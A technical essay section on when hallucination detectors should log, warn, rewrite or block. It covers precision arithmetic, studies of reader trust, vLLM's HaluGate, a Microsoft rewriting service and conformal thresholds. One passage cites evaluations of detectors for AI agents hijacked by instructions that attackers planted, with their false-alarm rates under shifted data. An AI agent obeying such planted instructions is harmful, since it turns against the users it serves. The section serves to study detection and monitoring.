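Gemini 3 Pro's figures come from about nine fixed answers and two broken ones, so its break-even point is very uncertain. Every break-even rate in the table except SAT's is above 2%. If a model with REIN's rates reviewed 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, it would fix about two and break about nine.

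## What a detector must achieve before it warns, rewrites or blocks

When errors are rare, a system that acts on every flag can easily do more harm than good, as the self-correcting models would at a base rate of 2%. Whether a flag is worth acting on depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm the action does if the flag is wrong.

### The rule for acting

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged claim is wrong. If the system acts on a wrong claim, it gains *g*. If it acts on a correct claim, it does harm *c*. On average it gains *pg* and loses (1 − p)c, so acting is worthwhile when

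p > c/(c + g)

The harm values in the table are illustrative. They use a scale on which a wrong claim that reaches the reader counts as 100.

| Action | Harm on a correct claim (c) | Gain on a wrong claim (g) | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | 0 | small | any |
| Run a further check | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Warn the reader | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Rewrite the claim | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Withhold a short answer | 100 | 100 | 50% |
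| Withhold a long answer over one claim | 900 | 100 | 90% |

A further check subtracts 5 units whether or not the claim is wrong, so the net gain from finding an error is 95. With an assumed repair success of 90% and break rate of 30%, the rewriting row gives the same 25% as the break-even formula in the chemistry section. Withholding a long answer needs the highest precision because the reader also loses its correct content.

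Higher stakes can lower the precision required to justify blocking an answer. If a wrong drug dose does 1,000 units of harm and a correct answer is still worth 100, withholding a short answer does more good than harm at any precision above about 9%. But in an emergency a correct dose may also be worth 1,000 units, which raises the required precision back to 50%.

The rule applies to each flag, but precision is an average over all of them. The Leiden verifier, which checked answers against retrieved documents, had a precision of 40% at its chosen threshold, but only 83 (16%) of the 534 least suspicious claims it flagged overlapped an annotated error. A rewriting step that needed at least 25% precision would look acceptable on average but do more harm than good on those 534 claims. A designer should therefore set the threshold where the least suspicious flags just satisfy the rule.

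### How readers respond to false warnings

The numbers for warnings are the hardest to estimate because they depend on how readers respond. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 people in the US the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw a verdict from ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline.

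ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, along with four of the true ones, so 82% of its "false" labels were right. Yet the labels did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Belief in the four mislabelled true headlines fell by 12.75 percentage points, while DeVerna and colleagues report no significant fall in belief in the false headlines that ChatGPT had labelled correctly. In the rule, *c* was measurable and *g* was close to zero, so almost no level of precision would have justified these warnings.

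Fact checks written by people did help, mainly by raising belief in true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, and a detector that marks only suspected errors confirms none. The experiment used an old model and half the headlines were false, so it does not show how people would react to a better detector or to one whose flags were mostly wrong.

Marking uncertain words in a text has also had mixed effects. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI advice. A standing disclaimer and highlights on uncertain words each reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but neither generally helped people judge when to follow the advice. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often but did not help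 them find its errors.

One possible reason is that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text, as *SpanUQ* (2026) warns. Neither *c* nor *g* includes this harm, because it comes from claims the detector passes. The harm is worst for errors a model makes confidently, since a detector based on uncertainty gives those its lowest scores.

False warnings also make later correct ones less useful. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the "cry wolf" effect, in which operators respond more slowly or less often after many false alarms. This has happened widely in hospitals. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms and sometimes switched them off.

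Not every study finds this effect. In the driving experiments of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings, and some earlier studies found that drivers complied about equally at different false-alarm rates. The 20% in the table is therefore a guess, and probably an optimistic one. If Axelsson is right that operators lose faith well before half of their alarms are false, the requirement would be above 50%.

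### How few false alarms that allows

Solving the precision formula for *f* gives the largest false-positive rate that still reaches a target precision *P*:

f = s·π(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P)

The second and third columns of the table use a base rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 0.8, so the detector finds 16 of the 20 errors in 1,000 claims. The last two columns use the bell-curve assumption from the section on probes.

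| Target precision | Largest false-positive rate | False alarms per 1,000 claims | AUC needed | Errors caught if AUC is 0.905 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.5% | 64 | 0.95 | 57% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 16 | 0.98 | 23% |
| 90% | 0.18% | 1.8 | 0.996 | 2% |

The allowed false-alarm rate is proportional to the detector's sensitivity and, when errors are rare, nearly proportional to the base rate. For a precision of 50%, the allowed rate is 8.9% at a base rate of 10% and 0.4% at a base rate of 0.5%. If a new model makes a quarter as many errors, its detector must raise about a quarter as many false alarms to keep the same precision.

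The easiest way to raise precision is to set a stricter threshold, but the detector then catches fewer errors, as the last column shows. A detector as good as the best of the hallucination probes could reach 50% precision by catching 23% of errors instead of 72%. At 90% precision it would catch only 2%. That last figure depends on the far tail of the curve and may be badly off, but a detector of this quality is clearly unsuited to withholding long answers.

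### Filters and second checks

Filtering out text that makes no factual claims can raise the base rate in what the detector checks. Any flag on a poem or a greeting is a false alarm. Suppose a detector has 50% precision at a base rate of 2%, and 60% of the traffic contains no factual claims. If a filter removes exactly that 60%, the base rate in the rest is 5% and precision rises to 72%. But filters make mistakes, and any factual question wrongly removed goes unchecked. *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild* (Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in customer-service conversations, where small talk and questions give a detector nothing to verify.

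A second check can raise precision much more. If the system acts only when two detectors both flag a claim, and their mistakes are independent, then

odds after two flags = odds before × (s₁/f₁) × (s₂/f₂)

Two copies of the example detector (*s* = 0.90, *f* = 0.10) with independent mistakes would catch 81% of errors and raise precision from 15.5% to 62% at a base rate of 2%. But *s₂* and *f₂* must be measured on claims that the first detector has already flagged. In the cardiology study, the second model upheld 46% of the first model's false alarms. With *f₂* = 0.46, the example pair's precision would be only 26%.

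Combining signals that fail in different ways should work better. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with the model's word probabilities. One of the paper's methods switches to the word probabilities when all the repeated answers mean the same thing, since semantic entropy can't reveal an error then. This is a way to catch more errors, but a designer who wants fewer false alarms would instead require both signals to flag an answer.

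Using a strong second model as the detector does not guarantee high precision either. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* tested models as checkers of a small model's answers to hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when 39% were wrong, which implies that it also rejected about 15% of the correct ones. That false alarm rate is acceptable for a checker that sends doubtful answers to a better model, at least when so many answers are wrong. If only 2% of answers were wrong, only about 12% of GPT-4.1's rejections would be right at the same error rates.

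### HaluGate, a filter and two checks

In December 2025, vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, released HaluGate, a detector that combines these methods. It is part of a router, a program that passes each query to a suitable model. HaluGate checks whether an answer agrees with what the model's tools returned. *Token-Level Truth* (vLLM, 2025), the post that introduced it, gives an example in which a database returns the correct dates and height for the Eiffel Tower, but the model replies that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

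A small classifier first reads the user's prompt and decides whether the answer will need fact-checking, and it was right on 96.4% of its validation examples. The post estimates that about 35% of production queries are not factual, while *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), a later paper on the whole router, puts the share at 40% to 60%.

If the prompt is factual and a tool has returned output, a second model marks each token of the answer that the output does not support. Used alone, this model has an F1 of 59%. By vLLM's own account, the model misses nearly half of all hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false.

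The last stage, an entailment check, compares each marked passage with the tool's output. If the output supports the passage, HaluGate drops the flag as a false alarm. Otherwise it records whether the output contradicts the passage or does not cover it. A contradiction gets the highest severity score.

The post doesn't give the full pipeline's precision or the base rate behind the 59%. Suppose 10% of tokens in the test data were hallucinated, compared with 2% in ordinary answers. The token detector's precision would then fall from 67% on the test data to 27% on ordinary answers. To raise precision to 50% while keeping 95% of the correct flags, the entailment check would have to discard 65% of the false flags, or 96% to reach 90% precision. These targets are harder to meet if the two models make the same mistakes, which they probably sometimes do because they have the same basic design and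 read the same tool output.

HaluGate is fast enough to run on every factual answer. It adds 76 milliseconds in the typical case and 162 when every stage is slow, compared with several seconds for a large model used as a judge. It slows down on long source material, where the detector alone needs about 365 milliseconds for 16,000 tokens of context.

When HaluGate flags an answer, the operator can have it log the flag, put a warning in the answer, block the answer, or add a warning header, which is a line of data that the receiving program can read but the user doesn't see. The post's examples all use the header. By the cost rule, this is sensible for a detector of unknown precision, because a false alarm in a header does no harm until another program acts on it. That program could, for example, hide only the answers that contradict the tool's output.

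vLLM Semantic Router's *Hallucination Detection* page recommends the header for development and monitoring, and blocking for high-stakes production use. HaluGate is off by default, but one of the page's examples, for agents that query databases, sets the action to "block". A single false flag is then enough to block an entire long answer. Unless the detector's precision has been measured, an operator can't know whether blocking would help.

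### A service that rewrites in production

*Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; later presented at NAACL 2025) reports results from a Microsoft service that checks summaries and other outputs against their source documents and acts on what it flags.

Three small models examine each output. One looks for names and numbers that aren't in the source, one checks whether the source supports each sentence, and one marks unsupported words. A decision-tree program combines their results into one score, so an operator can adjust a single threshold. GPT-4 rewrites whatever scores above it, and the service then checks the rewritten text.

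In an offline test on 630 bullet points from summaries, the service flagged 25. A human reviewer confirmed 15 of those as errors, for a precision of 60%, and found that rewriting had fixed 10 of the 15. The 10 false alarms among roughly 615 correct points give a false-positive rate of about 1.6%, the rate that the table allows for 50% precision. The confirmed errors alone made up 2.4% of the points, so this is one of the few published tests at a realistic base rate. But with only 25 flags, the true precision could be from about 41% to 77%.

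Wang and colleagues do not report how many errors the service missed among the other 605 points, or how rewriting affected the 10 correct points it had flagged. Even if rewriting had spoiled all 10, it would have corrected as many points as it spoiled. Blocking all 25 flagged points would have been worthwhile if a wrong point did more than two-thirds as much harm as a correct one did good.

On live traffic, the service flagged about 3% of outputs, and GPT-4 judged more than 80% of those flags correct. Some agreement was likely because GPT-4 had also labelled the service's training data. GPT-4's own precision was only 60% when measured against human labels on an internal benchmark of 1,400 summaries. Those labels were also imperfect. In 20 cases where GPT-4 and the annotators disagreed, the annotators were wrong in 11. The 80% is therefore hard to compare with the 60% from the offline test.

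The service at first blocked every flagged output, which withheld 3.2% of all outputs. Adding rewriting cut this to 0.58%. About 82% of the flagged outputs therefore reached users, but rewriting may not have corrected all of these. GPT-4 judged only "above 50%" of the rewrites successful, and some of the flagged outputs had been correct to begin with. The lower block rate shows that users lost fewer answers, but it is little help in estimating how many errors they still received.

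Figures from the system's own verifier can be badly wrong. In one experiment in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, the verifier's estimate of the error rate in delivered answers stayed at 3% while the true rate varied between 14% and 32%.

Microsoft's team tuned the detector for precision, to avoid withholding too many answers, and accepted weaker repairs in exchange for speed. In one test, a prompt that rewrote the whole text fixed 66% of hallucinations, while one that rewrote only the faulty sentences fixed 45% but produced less than a quarter as much text. With a break rate of 30%, this drop would raise the break-even precision from 31% to 40%. But rewriting only the faulty sentences also leaves more of the text alone, so it may break less. Rewriting added 4.7 seconds, but only for the 3% of outputs that needed it.

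### Testing an operating point

A false-positive rate of 0.2% is hard to verify because false alarms are so rare. If a detector's true rate is *f*, the chance that it raises no false alarms on *n* correct items is (1 − f)ⁿ. When *f* is 0.2% and *n* is 1,500, that chance is 5%. So if a detector raises no false alarms on 1,500 correct items, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below 0.2%. It takes about 180 items without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 1.6%, and 45 to show that it is below 6.5%.

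A single false alarm raises the first of these numbers from 1,500 to about 2,400. Good detectors will often fail even the smaller test. One with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% would get through 1,500 items without a false alarm only 22% of the time. The calculation assumes that the items are independent, so 1,500 claims from 50 answers provide less evidence than 1,500 claims from 1,500 answers.

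Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, met this limit with a related kind of detector, which looks for AI agents that have followed instructions planted by an attacker. One detector raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, but its true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 0.4%. At a base rate of 2%, its precision could then be as low as 77%.

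The team can also run the detector on live traffic without letting it act. HaluGate's log-only setting does this, and Microsoft's team sent copies of real traffic through different versions of its service. Checking the flags by hand measures precision directly and takes far less labelling. At the 50% point in the table, the detector flags 3.2% of claims, so about 3,100 claims yield 100 flags. Labelling those 100 gives the precision to within about ten percentage points, but the result holds only while the base rate stays the same.

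A test set should also include correct items that look wrong. One of the simpler detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of hard ones. With attacks making up 2% of sessions, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard. Making attacks a third as common would cause about the same drop. Across the eleven earlier evaluations they examined, the share of attacks in the test set ranged from 16% to 86%, but no evaluation varied the share within its own test set.

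Correct items that are hard for hallucination detectors to classify include references to very recent papers and values that follow a different convention from the database. A test set built from easily confirmed facts can leave these out.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Several recent systems set their thresholds with *conformal* methods, which turn a sample of labelled examples into a statistical guarantee. To limit false alarms, a team collects the detector's scores on *n* correct claims. For each new claim it calculates

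p-value = (1 + number of those scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If the system flags only claims with a p-value of at most 1%, it will flag at most 1% of correct claims on average. This holds whatever the distribution of the scores, but it requires the new correct claims to be *exchangeable* with the sample, meaning they could have come from the same source in any order.

With n correct claims, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 0.18% needs at least 551 correct claims. This is fewer than the 1,500 in the previous calculation because the guarantee holds only on average over possible samples. In more than a third of samples of 551, the real false-alarm rate would exceed 0.18%.

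*GridAnchor* (2026) uses these p-values to check what AI agents claim while managing an electricity system. It keeps separate samples for six types of claim because the detector's scores differ between them. It also tests all the claims in a step together and requires smaller p-values when only a few look suspicious. This helps limit the false alarms that build up over many claims, but it needs larger samples. With 40 claims and a 10% limit, a single suspicious claim needs a p-value of 0.25% or less, which requires a sample of at least 399.

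Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combine several uncertainty scores in a similar way. With a large enough sample, their limit on false alarms holds with a chosen level of confidence, not just on average. However, they report how many hallucinations the method catches at a false-positive rate of 10%. At that false-positive rate and a base rate of 2%, even a detector that caught every hallucination would have a precision of only 17%. The limit also does not cover correct answers to harder prompts, which are more likely to look suspicious, because the sample of correct cases contains only prompts that the model answered correctly at least 18 times out of 20.

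A guarantee that a detector will catch most hallucinations does not limit its false alarms. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested detectors that compare an answer's meaning with its source, setting thresholds to catch 95% of hallucinations. The detectors raised no false alarms when the errors were artificial, made by swapping answers between questions. When the errors came from real models, the detectors flagged 88% of the correct answers in RAGTruth and 100% in another test set. They still caught about 95% of the hallucinations, as any detector will if it flags nearly everything. A GPT-4o-mini judge with no guarantee caught 67% of the errors and flagged 7% of the correct answers.

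Other methods limit the errors in what the system accepts. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) sets a threshold for each category of medical fact, so that at most a chosen share of the accepted facts are wrong, and sends rejected facts to a person. This target can be too easy when errors are rare. If 2% of facts are wrong and the limit is 5%, a system that accepts everything meets it. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, controls hallucinations and omissions separately, so it can't meet its targets simply by deleting text.

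### When the traffic changes

All these guarantees depend on new text resembling the sample, and *Conformal Thinking* (2026) notes that a shift in the data tends to break them. A change in the base rate alone does less damage to a limit on *f*, because *f* is measured only on correct claims. It still changes precision, and a limit on the share of errors among accepted claims may no longer hold.

New subjects, tools or models can change the false-positive rate, *f*. Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector that had a false-positive rate of 0.1% on familiar material. In three subject areas it had not seen in training, the rate was 4.6%, 4.9% and 10.6%. If its sensitivity had stayed near 80%, its precision at a base rate of 2% would have fallen from about 94% to between 13% and 26%. In two other areas its sensitivity fell instead, to 35% and 62%.

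They also tried adjusting thresholds without new labels, so that each detector flagged the same share of sessions as before. This partly helped one detector but cut another's sensitivity to between 12% and 27%. Keeping the flag rate constant is also a poor goal when a new model makes fewer mistakes, because more of the flags would be false alarms.

*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends a guarantee to shifted data but assumes the team knows how much more or less common each kind of case has become, which is a strong assumption for a new model whose errors nobody has labelled yet. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) has a more practical method for controlling agents' tool calls. It measures how far the detector's scores have drifted and recalibrates when the drift nears the level at which the old threshold broke its limit in tests. Its guarantee still doesn't cover tools missing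 from the calibration data. A team that adds a tool or switches to a new model has to label a new sample, and until then it can go back to logging flags without acting on them.
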